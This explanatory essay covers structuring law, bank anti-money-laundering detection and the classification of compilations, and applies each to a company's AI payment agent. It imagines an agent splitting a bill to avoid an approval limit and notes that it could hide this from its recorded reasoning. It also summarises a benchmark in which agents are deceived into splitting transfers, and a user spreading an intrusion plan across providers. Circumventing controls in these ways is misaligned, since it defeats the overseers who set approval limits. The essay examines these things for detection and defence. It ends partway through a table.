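In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The IRS later wrote to people whose money it had taken and received 464 petitions. It granted 174 of these and returned about $9.9 million, according to Fort (2018), in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation, Internal Revenue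 Service*. The IRS also recommended that the Department of Justice grant another 194.

Congress made the main restriction permanent in 2019. Under the U.S. Code, the IRS may use civil forfeiture for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to notify owners within 30 days, and owners can demand a prompt court hearing. Splitting lawful cash to avoid a report is still a crime, and the new limits apply only to the IRS.

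### The case for the rule

Without a rule against splitting, a reporting threshold catches only people who don't know about it or don't mind being reported. A drug dealer who knows the threshold could avoid a report by depositing $9,900 every day. The government also can't wait until it has proved the underlying crime before acting against splitting, because the reports exist to help it find such crimes.

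Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigation, defended the seizures as lawful. In a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, he wrote that the act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of funds. TIGTA did not dispute this, but objected that the IRS had used a forfeiture programme meant for disrupting criminal enterprises mostly against people who weren't running one.

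People may also owe tax on money they earned lawfully. In 39 of the 229 interviews, owners acknowledged that they wanted to keep their transactions from the government, and one "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar". TIGTA considered tax audits an appropriate response, but found evidence of an audit in only five of the 301 investigations it sampled. In most of the cases where the IRS found no tax crimes, it had looked for them. An ordinary audit might still have found unpaid tax that didn't amount to a crime, so the true number of violations is probably higher than the 21 known.

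### Adding up the agent's four payments

Neither federal rule covers the office agent's four payments of $4,500, because they are not cash transactions and the company set the $5,000 limit itself. But the company could copy either rule.

The company could copy the aggregation rule by treating all payments to one vendor on one day as a single payment and requiring a manager's approval if the total reached $5,000. If the agent made all four payments on Monday, the system would stop the second because it would bring the total to $9,000, but it would stop none of them if the agent made one payment a day.

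A 30-day window would catch the daily payments but not the cleaning firm that bills $4,500 every quarter. An agent could get around it by paying every 31 days, but the vendor would then receive the last payment 93 days after the first. A one-year window would catch those payments too, but it would also send the cleaning firm's second bill to a manager. The company can accept such false alarms because a manager can review each one in a few minutes. Similarly, a CTR is not an accusation and doesn't stop the transaction.

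The company also has to decide which payments to add together. If it keeps a total for each manager who gives the agent instructions, four managers could each order one payment to the same vendor and no total would reach the limit. A total for each vendor solves this, unless the vendor sends invoices under two names. The cash rule has the same weakness, since a bank adds up only the transactions it knows are for one person.

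An agent's separate sessions and helper agents are much like the branches of a bank, and the company's payment system can keep one total for all of them. Two payment systems that do not share records are more like two banks, and neither will detect that the other has already paid the vendor.

Adding up actions also requires a meaningful quantity to total, which the calendar task lacks. Three trips to a small city may reveal an acquisition, while 30 trips to the company's own factory reveal nothing.

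### Evidence of an agent's purpose

A purpose test does not depend on a total or a time window, so it could cover payments made 31 days apart, and even a user who tells the agent to search the calendars for signs of a secret deal. But it requires evidence of why someone took the steps, and that evidence differs among the four ways the payments could come about.

| How the four payments came about | Who meant to avoid approval | Where the evidence would be |
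|---|---|---|
| A manager told the agent to split an $18,000 bill | The manager | The manager's message |
| The vendor hid an instruction in the invoice | The vendor | The text of the invoice |
| The agent split the bill because the approver was on leave | No human being | The agent's plan and earlier actions |
| The vendor sent four genuine invoices | Nobody | The invoices and the orders behind them |

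In the third case, an investigator could look for the same elements the government must prove about a person. The payment log shows the split. If the agent's instructions mention the $5,000 limit, they show that the agent had the relevant information. The evidence would be stronger if the agent first tried to pay $18,000 at once, was refused, and then made four smaller payments, much like the purchases that the Ratzlafs cancelled. The agent's plan might also contain a line such as "pay in four parts to stay under the approval limit".

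Investigators seldom have a written record of a person's reasoning from the time of the act, so an agent's recorded reasoning could be unusually good evidence. But the record may be incomplete, because a model can act on something it doesn't mention. If developers trained an agent not to write about splitting in its reasoning, it might stop mentioning it but continue to do it.

The company can also give the agent the same invoice and the same information again, but with an approval limit of $20,000, an experiment that would be impossible with a human suspect. If the agent usually makes one payment with the higher limit and four with the lower one, the limit is causing the split. The company would need several runs with each limit, because a model's choices vary from run to run.

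Amounts just under the limit should count as weak evidence on their own, because the cleaning firm's bills fit the same pattern. The IRS seizures show the risk of acting on a pattern before asking for an explanation. The company can read the agent's record and ask the manager before blocking a vendor or withdrawing the agent's permissions.

### Legal purpose and deterrence

Even if an experiment showed that the limit caused the split, the agent could not be guilty of an offence like structuring. Section 5324 applies to a "person", which in federal law means a human being or an organisation such as a company. Courts can attribute an employee's intention to the employer, but it is far from clear that they would treat a plan in a software log as the employer's intention if no employee shared it.

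A company can avoid this difficulty in its own rules by forbidding an agent to split any amount that it would have sent as a single payment under a higher limit. This rule depends only on how the agent behaves under different limits, so nobody has to decide whether software can have intentions.

The threat of five years in prison may stop a gambler from going from bank to bank to split a cash transaction, but an AI agent has no freedom or money to lose. Its developer can retrain it and the company can restrict it, but neither measure works as a threat. A penalty could deter a manager who orders a split, or a vendor who plants an instruction and expects someone to trace it.

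When an agent splits a payment unprompted, a penalty could influence only the company that uses the agent or the developer that trained the model. Neither had the purpose that an offence like structuring requires, so their liability would need another basis, such as a duty to total the agent's payments and act on the result. The law on cash offers a precedent, because it makes the bank responsible for adding up cash transactions and reporting them. FinCEN also requires banks to have systems that can identify suspicious transactions, so a bank can't excuse itself by not looking. If a penalty depended on finding an evasive plan in the agent's log, companies would have a reason not to keep logs.

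## How banks look for split transactions

A bank rarely knows why a customer has split a sum of cash. Its software searches for patterns that splitting would produce, and its staff decide which ones to report.

### From an alert to a report

*GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, which starts with simple if-then rules that flag large transactions, or several smaller ones that add up to a large amount. Suppose a bank keeps a rolling sum of each customer's cash deposits over ten days and flags any total above $15,000. The restaurant owner who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday avoids a CTR, but her rolling sum reaches $19,800 and sets off an alert. The bank could also flag the third deposit between $9,000 and $10,000 in a month, or add up deposits across accounts that share an address.

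Banks keep these internal thresholds secret. US banks generally set them below the public $10,000 limit, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025).

Bank staff then check each alert against the customer's history and outside information, such as who owns a company. They might find that the restaurant always takes in about $5,000 a day and dismiss the alert. They combine the remaining alerts into cases, and experienced investigators decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

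A bank must report suspected structuring even if it has no proof. FinCEN (2025), in joint guidance with the banking regulators, explains that a bank must file a SAR if transactions total at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that someone designed them to evade a reporting requirement. It normally has 30 days from when it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report is confidential, so the customer gets no chance to correct a mistaken suspicion.

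### How many reports there are, and how many get used

US financial institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 59,000 CTRs and 13,000 SARs a day. Three years earlier, the annual totals were 20.6 million and 4.3 million.

All of these reports go into one database, which officials searched 63.9 million times that year. According to IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), in 88.6% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened, the main subject already appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a report. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, so CTRs started only about 1% of all investigations. Investigators mostly use CTRs to learn more about people they already suspect.

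There is no official figure for the share of reports that proved useful. FinCEN counts about 20,000 SARs that named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes, equal to about 0.4% of a year's filings. The true share is higher, because the FBI is only one of hundreds of agencies that use the database, and a report may become useful years later. In a FinCEN survey, 86% of users said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination, but this doesn't show how useful a typical report is.

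There is even less evidence on false alarms. Deprez and colleagues write that automatic alerts include many false positives, but give no rate for real banks. Official statistics cover only filed reports, not the alerts that staff dismissed. FinCEN confirmed in 2025 that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, which makes a reliable false-alarm rate harder to compile.

Most alerts will probably be false even if the rules are good. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and a rule flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. The rule would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 92% of its alerts would be false. Banks therefore need people to review the alerts.

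### Money that spreads out and gathers again

Adding up each customer's deposits does not detect smurfing, in which several people deposit the money. Suppose someone with $45,000 in cash gives $9,000 to each of five people, who deposit it in their own accounts and then transfer it to a single account. No depositor reaches $10,000, and the bank's records show five separate customers. Deprez and colleagues add that many rules check the payments between each pair of accounts separately, so they would also miss the total transferred to the single account.

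The pattern is easier to see in a network where each account is a point and each payment is a line. In scatter-gather, money spreads from one account to several others, then collects in a single account. In gather-scatter, which is common in cryptocurrency laundering, one account collects money from many others and sends it out again. Cash from outside the bank has no sending account, so this method works best once the money is moving between accounts.

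GARG-AML gives each account a score for how closely its surroundings resemble such a pattern. The direct counterparties of the account are the middle group, and their other counterparties are the far group. If *d* is the share of possible links that exist, then

score = *d*(middle to far) − weighted average of *d*(within middle) and *d*(within far).

Each weight is the number of possible links within a group. The score runs from −1 to 1. If an account pays five smurfs and they all pay one other account, all five possible links between the middle and far groups exist. The smurfs don't pay each other, so the score is 1.

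Ordinary activity can hide the pattern. Suppose each of the five smurfs also deals with four accounts that the other smurfs do not, such as a landlord's or an employer's. The far group now has 21 accounts, and only 25 of the 105 possible links between the groups exist. If there are no links within either group, the score falls to 0.24, although the laundering payments have not changed.

Deprez and colleagues tested the method on 66 artificial networks into which they had inserted smurfing patterns. On average, 53% of the ten highest-scoring accounts took part in smurfing. A decision tree trained on labelled examples, which also used the scores of neighbouring accounts, raised this to 98%. Some patterns were much harder to detect than others. When the smurfs were new accounts added between existing customers, 65% of the tree's top ten were correct, but only 34% were correct when the smurfs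 were existing accounts with other transactions.

The researchers also used two larger banking simulations from IBM, in which far fewer accounts launder money. The table shows how many of the 1,000 most suspicious accounts were launderers, meaning accounts where more than 10% of transactions were laundering. GraphSAGE is a neural network that learns from an account's connections to other accounts.

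| Method | Simulation with 515,080 accounts | Simulation with 2,054,390 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 4 | About 2 |
| GARG-AML with a decision tree | 175 | 38 |
| GraphSAGE, links only | 40 | 27 |
| GraphSAGE with amounts and other details | 717 | 480 |

GARG-AML did far better than chance, but most of its alerts would have been false. It does not use the size or timing of payments, and GraphSAGE's results suggest that such details matter a lot. The comparison somewhat favours GraphSAGE, because these figures cover all kinds of laundering and GARG-AML targets only two. GARG-AML's advantage is that an investigator can see which links produced a score and describe them in a SAR, while a neural network's scores are hard to explain.

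To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers first divided the network into communities and deleted the links between them. In the smaller simulation, this removed only 4% of the scatter-gather payments but 57% of the gather-scatter ones. The scoring could therefore miss a launderer whose accounts belonged to different communities.

### Testing whether launderers know the thresholds

Criminals who learned a bank's secret threshold from an employee could keep their payments just below it. Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of this at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They examined about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019, and kept the types and thresholds confidential.

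Their test uses an idea from tax research. If people adjust their behaviour to a threshold, there should be too many transactions just below it and too few above it. The researchers sorted the transactions by size on a logarithmic scale and fitted a smooth curve to those away from the threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many transactions would have fallen near the threshold if nobody had known about it. They then added the excess below the threshold to the shortfall above it, and repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to see whether the result could be due to chance.

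They found no evidence of smurfing in either set. The bank also abolished one threshold in 2020 or 2021, so they compared the month before its removal with the same period a year later. If launderers had been avoiding the threshold, transaction sizes should have changed. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.26). They did find differences over longer periods, but those periods included a Covid-19 lockdown, which had probably changed how people paid.

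The test could have missed a small amount of smurfing. In simulations based on the bank's data, it always detected smurfing when launderers split 0.5% of the original transactions. When they split only 0.1%, or 49 transactions in the smaller set, it found nothing in that set. In the larger set, two of three versions of the test detected the smurfing. The test also assumes that launderers stay close to the threshold. Someone who always deposited a third of the permitted amount would leave no cluster just below the threshold.

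A company could apply the same test to its agent's payments and look for an unexpectedly high number just under the $5,000 approval limit. A firm with 40 staff probably makes too few payments for a reliable result. The limit would also be harder to keep secret, because the agent needs to know when to ask for approval. The company could keep a separate alert threshold out of the agent's instructions, although an agent that can see the alerts or their consequences might infer it.

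### The rules in late 2026

In its guidance of 9 October 2025, FinCEN tells banks not to treat amounts near $10,000 as suspicious in themselves, and writes that the "mere presence" of such transactions is not enough to require a SAR. The guidance does not change the law, and banks may still use automatic alerts for these amounts.

FinCEN temporarily tightened reporting rules near the Mexican border. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, in listed counties and postal areas had to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and verify each customer's identity. The order applied from 7 March to 2 September 2026, though newly covered businesses had until 6 April to comply. Someone with $9,900 would have needed at least ten transactions to avoid a report, instead of one. But many people sending wages home would also have had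 to identify themselves.

The Treasury may raise the thresholds. In July 2026 FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers that officials were discussing this "at the highest levels" of the Treasury (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). PYMNTS reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also considering whether the rules should take account of how long a bank has known a customer. Neither change had been published as a rule, and FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes did not include higher thresholds.

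Anthony, of the Cato Institute, argues for adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation. He points out that $10,000 could buy two Corvettes when the government set the threshold, and that nobody has published data showing it is the best amount for catching criminals. The small share of investigations that begin with a currency transaction report (CTR) supports his case.

The IRS figures also show that a higher threshold could deprive investigators of useful reports. Among the investigations opened in 2025 whose main subject had a CTR, 89.1% involved at least one report in which a bank had added up several transactions. When a CTR alone had started the investigation, roughly seven in ten subjects had such a combined report for less than $20,000. Doubling the threshold would eliminate those reports. It would also let each smurf carry almost $20,000 instead of almost $10,000, although fewer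 honest customers would have reason to split their cash.

Banks must keep and pass on identifying information for transfers of $3,000 or more. A 2020 proposal would have lowered this threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States, and Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* notes that it would also have covered cryptocurrency. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew the proposal on 9 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The withdrawal leaves the cash rules unchanged, but investigators will have fewer records for connecting small international transfers than the proposal would have given them.

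### Agents that split transfers when pressed

*FinVault* tests whether an attacker can persuade a financial agent to break such rules. In one of its 31 simulated workplaces, the agent reviews international transfers and has instructions to prevent structuring. It has a tool that splits a transfer into parts. The attacker might ask the agent to split $50,000 into ten payments of $5,000 to avoid an automatic report.

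In a published example, the attacker claims that the IT department is testing the system and that no real money will move. The agent then calls the tool to split 1,000,000 into ten parts. *FinVault* reports a 100% success rate for this kind of attack but does not give the number of attempts or name the models tested.

The benchmark's overall results cover 856 attacks of many kinds on ten models from 2025 or earlier. Attacks succeeded in 6.7% of cases against Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 50.0% against Qwen3-Max. The test shows that deception can get an agent to split a transfer, but these combined rates do not show how often this works. The results for anti-money-laundering tasks do not show it either, because the benchmark lists the transfer scenario under securities.

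The attack is also easier to block than real smurfing. The agent splits the transaction with one call to a tool built for splitting, so a check on each action could refuse the call or require approval. Ten ordinary payments on different days would get past such a check.

General safety filters were a poor substitute for such a rule. Llama Guard 4 detected the most attacks, 61.1%, but also flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 43.9% of legitimate requests but only 37.4% of attacks.

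There is little public evidence that criminals already use agents to run whole laundering schemes. FinCEN lists twelve alerts, notices and analyses from fiscal year 2025, on subjects including drug cartels and Chinese laundering networks. The only one whose subject involves AI is about fraud using deepfakes (convincing fake images, voices or videos). Automated laundering could still be happening, because the list ends in September 2025 and a bank often can't tell whether a person or a program ordered a transfer. Stronger evidence would be an agent's logs from a real case, matched to the payments it made.

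Automation would nevertheless give launderers a clear advantage. Jensen and colleagues assume that launderers keep payments just below a threshold because many tiny payments take more work to manage. An agent could schedule hundreds of small transfers with little extra work, which would weaken that assumption and make the test for clusters of payments just below the threshold less useful. But the agent could not carry cash to a bank counter, and it would still need accounts that banks had opened for real people or companies.

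### Identity, shared records and investigators

Sums and links between accounts are useful only if the bank knows who owns the accounts. Banks therefore verify their customers' identities and, for companies, check who the owners are. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to relieve banks of repeating the check on owners whenever an existing customer opens another account, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026). Banks would still have to check who owns a company when it first becomes a customer. A provider of AI agents that asks only for an email address can't tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one.

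Even with verified identities, a bank sees only part of the network. In the smaller IBM simulation, Deprez and colleagues found that the largest bank could see on average 7% of the accounts two steps away from its clients, and the 50 largest banks together 42%. Pooling did not clearly improve GARG-AML's scores. The largest bank's scores were unreliable even when the whole network was visible, so a fuller record does not help much if the method for analysing it is weak. The simulation was also unlike any real banking system, with more than 30,000 banks, half of which had four clients or fewer.

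US law provides two ways around this limited view. Banks send their reports to FinCEN's common database, where investigators can connect customers of different banks. Registered institutions may also share information directly with each other to identify money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN counts more than 7,200 registered institutions, but only about 65,480 SARs in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.

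The office company is in a better position than most banks, because it knows its employees and can keep all its agents' payments in one system. But someone still has to look into the alerts. If the system produced 200 a day, nobody would read them carefully, and a real split could go unnoticed among the false alarms.

A provider that offers agents to the public has a harder problem. Suppose a user divides a plan to break into a computer network into 20 harmless-looking coding tasks and gives them to agents from five providers, using four accounts at each. A provider that links its four accounts sees four tasks from one user, while one that doesn't sees what look like four unrelated users with one task each. If the providers share no records, an investigator at any one of them can ask about at most four of the 20 tasks and cannot see that one person is collecting all the results. If that provider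 closes the accounts, the user can move the remaining tasks to another.

Sharing complete records would restore the overall view but greatly reduce privacy, since conversations with an agent can reveal far more than a list of payments. Deprez and colleagues note that privacy and commercial interests already prevent banks from sharing all their transaction data. They suggest federated learning, in which institutions train a common model without exchanging raw data, but existing methods would need changes to handle links between institutions. Providers could instead share only the details of accounts they already suspect. That would help against a user one provider has caught, but not if each of the five considers its share of the tasks harmless.

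## Classifying a compilation of unclassified facts

Unlike cash deposits, the trips, room bookings and legal bills that pointed to the office's secret acquisition can't be added up. Unclassified documents can't be either, so government officials have to judge a collection by what a reader could learn from it.

### The rule in Executive Order 13526

US presidents set most of the rules on official secrets by executive order. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an official classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. Information is Confidential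 if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified.

Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the order's usual standards and that the items do not reveal separately. Suppose officials fill out one form to order cold-weather clothing for a military unit, another to book its flights for 3 March, and a third to hire interpreters. Together, the forms could reveal where and when the unit will deploy, which is a military plan. A much larger file of unclassified forms has to stay unclassified if combining them reveals nothing new.

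The order was still in force in August 2026, after both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had kept it. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the office that oversees classification, names it as the source of the current rules.

### How a classification guide applies the rule

Only a small number of officials, called original classification authorities, may decide that something is secret for the first time. Everyone else makes derivative decisions, which apply the original ones, often by following a classification guide that lists the secret elements of a programme and the level of each. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide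 counts. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. When Obama signed the order, agencies were using more than two thousand guides, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy.

Who can classify a compilation also depends on whether a guide covers it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, anyone who applies a guide can mark a combination that existing guidance covers. If a combination reveals something new, that person must refer it to an original classification authority. The executive order requires employees and contractors to protect new material they believe is secret while they wait, and gives the responsible agency 30 days to decide.

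In July 2008 the head of the US Navy issued a dozen instructions telling classifiers to consider compilations whenever they updated a guide. The stated reason was the large volume of data on the Navy's networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instructions, called classification by compilation disputed and open to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

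The Department of Defense's current department-wide guidance, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), is stricter about volume. Officials should not classify a collection merely because it contains a lot of data. The combination must reveal something that the parts do not, and officials must be able to explain the damage. They must also record the decision in the security classification guide, clearly enough for users to know what is classified, at what level and for how long, and review each guide at least every five years.

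The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Developing Security Classification Guides* (2013), which the 2025 manual replaced, contains a model for such entries, in which an item is unclassified when X is not revealed, Confidential when X is revealed, and Secret when X and Y are revealed. For the deployment, a guide might leave a unit's flight dates unclassified but make them Secret in any document that also gives the destination. Each paragraph of a planning memo could then be marked unclassified while the memo as a whole was Secret. The clerks who order clothing and book flights could keep using ordinary forms.

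Under the 2025 manual, officials should also consider whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence", but the manual gives no method for deciding this. Elsewhere it requires authors to supply their compilation tables in a spreadsheet, as a first step towards guides that software can read.

### The objection that the parts should be secret instead

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, thought that officials who classified compilations were usually covering up an earlier mistake. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) argues that if a collection reveals nothing beyond its parts, there is nothing to classify. If it does reveal a secret, someone was wrong to leave all the parts unclassified, and officials should classify the ones that reveal it. Quist compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, where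 hiding the picture requires holding back at least one key piece.

In practice, classifying a compilation does not protect the unclassified facts in it. An adversary who can get those facts lawfully can compile them again. Meanwhile, the government pays for safes and security clearances, and its employees learn to take classification labels less seriously.

Quist allowed an exception when the compiler adds information. An expert who picks the few reliable figures out of hundreds of published ones has added a judgment, which may be secret. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance similarly allowed officials to classify the fact that a list was complete or that it represented an official evaluation.

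One of Quist's supporting arguments is weak because it assumes that damage adds up item by item, which is the point in dispute. Quist reasons that releasing one unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does none either. But the two salary averages, each harmless on its own, exposed Ana when they were combined.

The Defense Department replied in the 1980s that a combination could, in unusual circumstances, provide an "added factor" that no single item contained. Quist cites a puzzle from another classification specialist that shows why this is plausible. The location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. Officials have no key location to withhold, because every silo matters about as much as every other. They could classify some of the locations, but people who live nearby can presumably see the silos.

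The same puzzle also exposes a weakness in the reply. If one location is unclassified and 500 are classified, someone has to decide whether 23 are classified, or 499. A guide could set the limit at 50, but any number would be arbitrary, and two people could get around it by each asking for 49.

The order in force when Quist wrote did not expressly mention compilations. Section 1.7(e) of the present order is consistent with part of the objection, since it requires the new relationship itself to qualify as secret. Contrary to the objection's conclusion, however, officials do not then have to classify any of the parts. Leaving the parts unclassified makes sense if many people need them for routine work and an adversary is unlikely to have all of them or to know which ones belong together.

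Classifying a compilation but not its parts works better when the parts are hard to find and assemble. Quist considered a rule that would classify any compilation that took substantial effort to produce, but rejected it for work that needed no expertise. For scientific data, where effort did count, he mentions a guideline of 15 person-years from the wartime atomic bomb project. The effort required protects a compilation much less now that an agent can collect the parts in minutes, as Li's did with the anonymous interviews. An official who leaves the parts unclassified, assuming nobody will bother to collect them, therefore takes a greater risk than in 1991.

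### The hydrogen bomb article

The government made an especially serious claim of this kind in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of debates about nuclear weapons. He had read published material, interviewed scientists and toured weapons plants with the government's permission. The Department of Energy obtained a draft and concluded that it contained secret weapons data. The magazine refused to let the department rewrite the article, and in March 1979 the government sued to stop publication.

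Executive orders on classification could not have applied to Morland's own work, because they cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act covers data on the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces the data, and it allows the government to ask a court for an injunction against disclosure.

The government denied that everything in the article was public, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had helped develop nuclear weapons, supported that denial in a sworn statement. The government also argued that even facts in the public domain could become secret if someone combined them in a way that would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

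The magazine relied on the First Amendment's protection of the press. It argued that the government could not make public information secret again, and that a writer without a security clearance had worked out the article's contents from what people were willing to print, show or tell him. Scientists who supported the magazine pointed out that an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, already contained much of the same information.

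Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He considered wrongly allowing publication, which could lead to nuclear war, far worse than wrongly restricting free speech. He also found that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that were not public, so the ruling does not establish that a collection of purely public facts can be secret.

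The injunction did not last long. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on weapon design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government nuclear laboratory. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the bomb's workings in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

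The government kept one article out of print for about six months. By suing, it also confirmed that Morland had got something important right, much as a query auditor's refusal to answer can reveal a salary. An order against one compiler did not bind others with access to the same sources.

### The mosaic theory in court

Under the mosaic theory, an agency can withhold a document that is harmless on its own, even if nobody has yet combined it with others, by arguing that an adversary might already have the other pieces.

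American judges developed the idea in cases about intelligence work. In 1972, a federal appeals court considering a former CIA officer's plans to publish observed that a fact that seems trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broader view. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over government surveillance of their messages. The court wrote that modern intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair.

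The argument became important under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The act's first exemption covers properly classified information. If an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue, and a judge has to decide whether the exemption applies.

Courts at first disagreed about whether the government could withhold a list of unclassified titles. The Defense Department published indexes of its technical reports for years, then began to classify them because the titles together revealed trends in military research. In 1976 a court ordered it to release all the unclassified titles. Two years later another court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its policy studies, including the unclassified titles. The list was in date order, which the council said would show foreign analysts what worried the president and how the government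 reacted to events. The judge did not decide whether the requester could have an edited list with the titles in scrambled order.

*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) came close to a case of structuring. A reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army argued that the complete set was secret. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because 168 people could each have asked about a different unit. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt very early and refused the requests. The appeals court sided with the Army. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential, as Quist recommends.

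The Supreme Court considered the mosaic argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). From 1953 to 1966 the CIA had funded MKULTRA, a programme of research into controlling human behaviour. Some experiments used people who did not know they were subjects. A lawyer and a doctor from a consumer group asked for the names of the institutions and researchers involved. The CIA named 59 institutions that had agreed to be named, but withheld the names of 21 others and of the individual researchers.

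The CIA relied on a different exemption, for information that another statute protects. The National Security Act of 1947 made the agency's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". A lower court had limited this protection to sources who would not have helped without a promise of secrecy. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and also allowed the CIA to withhold the names of institutions, because a foreign intelligence service might use them to identify the researchers. The Court reasoned that small pieces of data can help to fit other pieces together even when they are not obviously important themselves, and that the director, rather than judges, should weigh that risk.

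Agencies used the argument more boldly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government had detained more than 700 people on immigration grounds during its investigation, and civil liberties groups asked for their names. In 2003 a divided appeals court allowed the government to withhold the names because a complete list would give terrorists a "composite picture" of the investigation. The detainees were free to contact lawyers and the press, so in principle many of the names could still become public.

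More recently, agencies have used similar reasoning for material that anyone can buy. The Department of Justice's guide to the act cites a 2017 case about printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal documents. The court accepted that releasing the printouts could reveal national security information that was not evident from each document on its own. This is plausible because the choice of which documents to print can show what government lawyers were working on, even if the documents are available to any subscriber.

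### Why judges defer, and Pozen's critique

Judges have several reasons for accepting such claims. Predictions of harm are always partly speculative, so a court that demanded proof of actual harm would have to wait until the harm had happened. Judges also know less than intelligence officers about what a foreign service has already collected, and the president is responsible for national security. According to the Department of Justice, a court asks whether an agency's assessment of the danger is reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith, and does not have to agree with it. The Supreme Court said in *Sims* that an agency's explanation for withholding something might itself give an adversary useful information.

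David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined this line of cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted the theory as an essentially valid description of how intelligence services work, but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could test. If an official claims that an unnamed adversary could combine a document with other unnamed pieces of information, a judge cannot check whether the adversary has those pieces or whether they would fit, and no evidence could prove the official wrong.

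A claim of this kind also has no natural limit. Under the mosaic theory, any detail might be the missing piece, so a document's triviality is no longer a reason to release it. Pozen argued that this conflicts with the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to justify secrecy one record at a time. Journalists and historians also combine small details, and a detail that might help a foreign spy may also help a reporter uncover an illegal programme. Pozen therefore wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely, although precedent was against it.

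This criticism does not answer the argument that judges lack the knowledge to do better, but judges can insist on details. A claim that the names of 21 institutions would lead to their researchers is specific enough for a judge to examine, even if the judge eventually defers, unlike a claim that "bits and pieces" might help someone somehow. Judges also have some practice in telling weak claims from strong ones. In a 2018 case that the Department of Justice describes, a court upheld secrecy for information about detainees' health and movements, but not about their reactions to being told they were being moved.

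Agencies also hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but does not meet the standard for classification. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a proposal to let the defence secretary withhold such information from people who request it, which could affect a wide range of records.

### A guide for the office agent

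The company could write its own guide to combinations of facts that would reveal a secret. The labels would apply to what the agent writes, not to the records it reads.

| What the agent's answer reveals | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| One executive's trip | Any employee |
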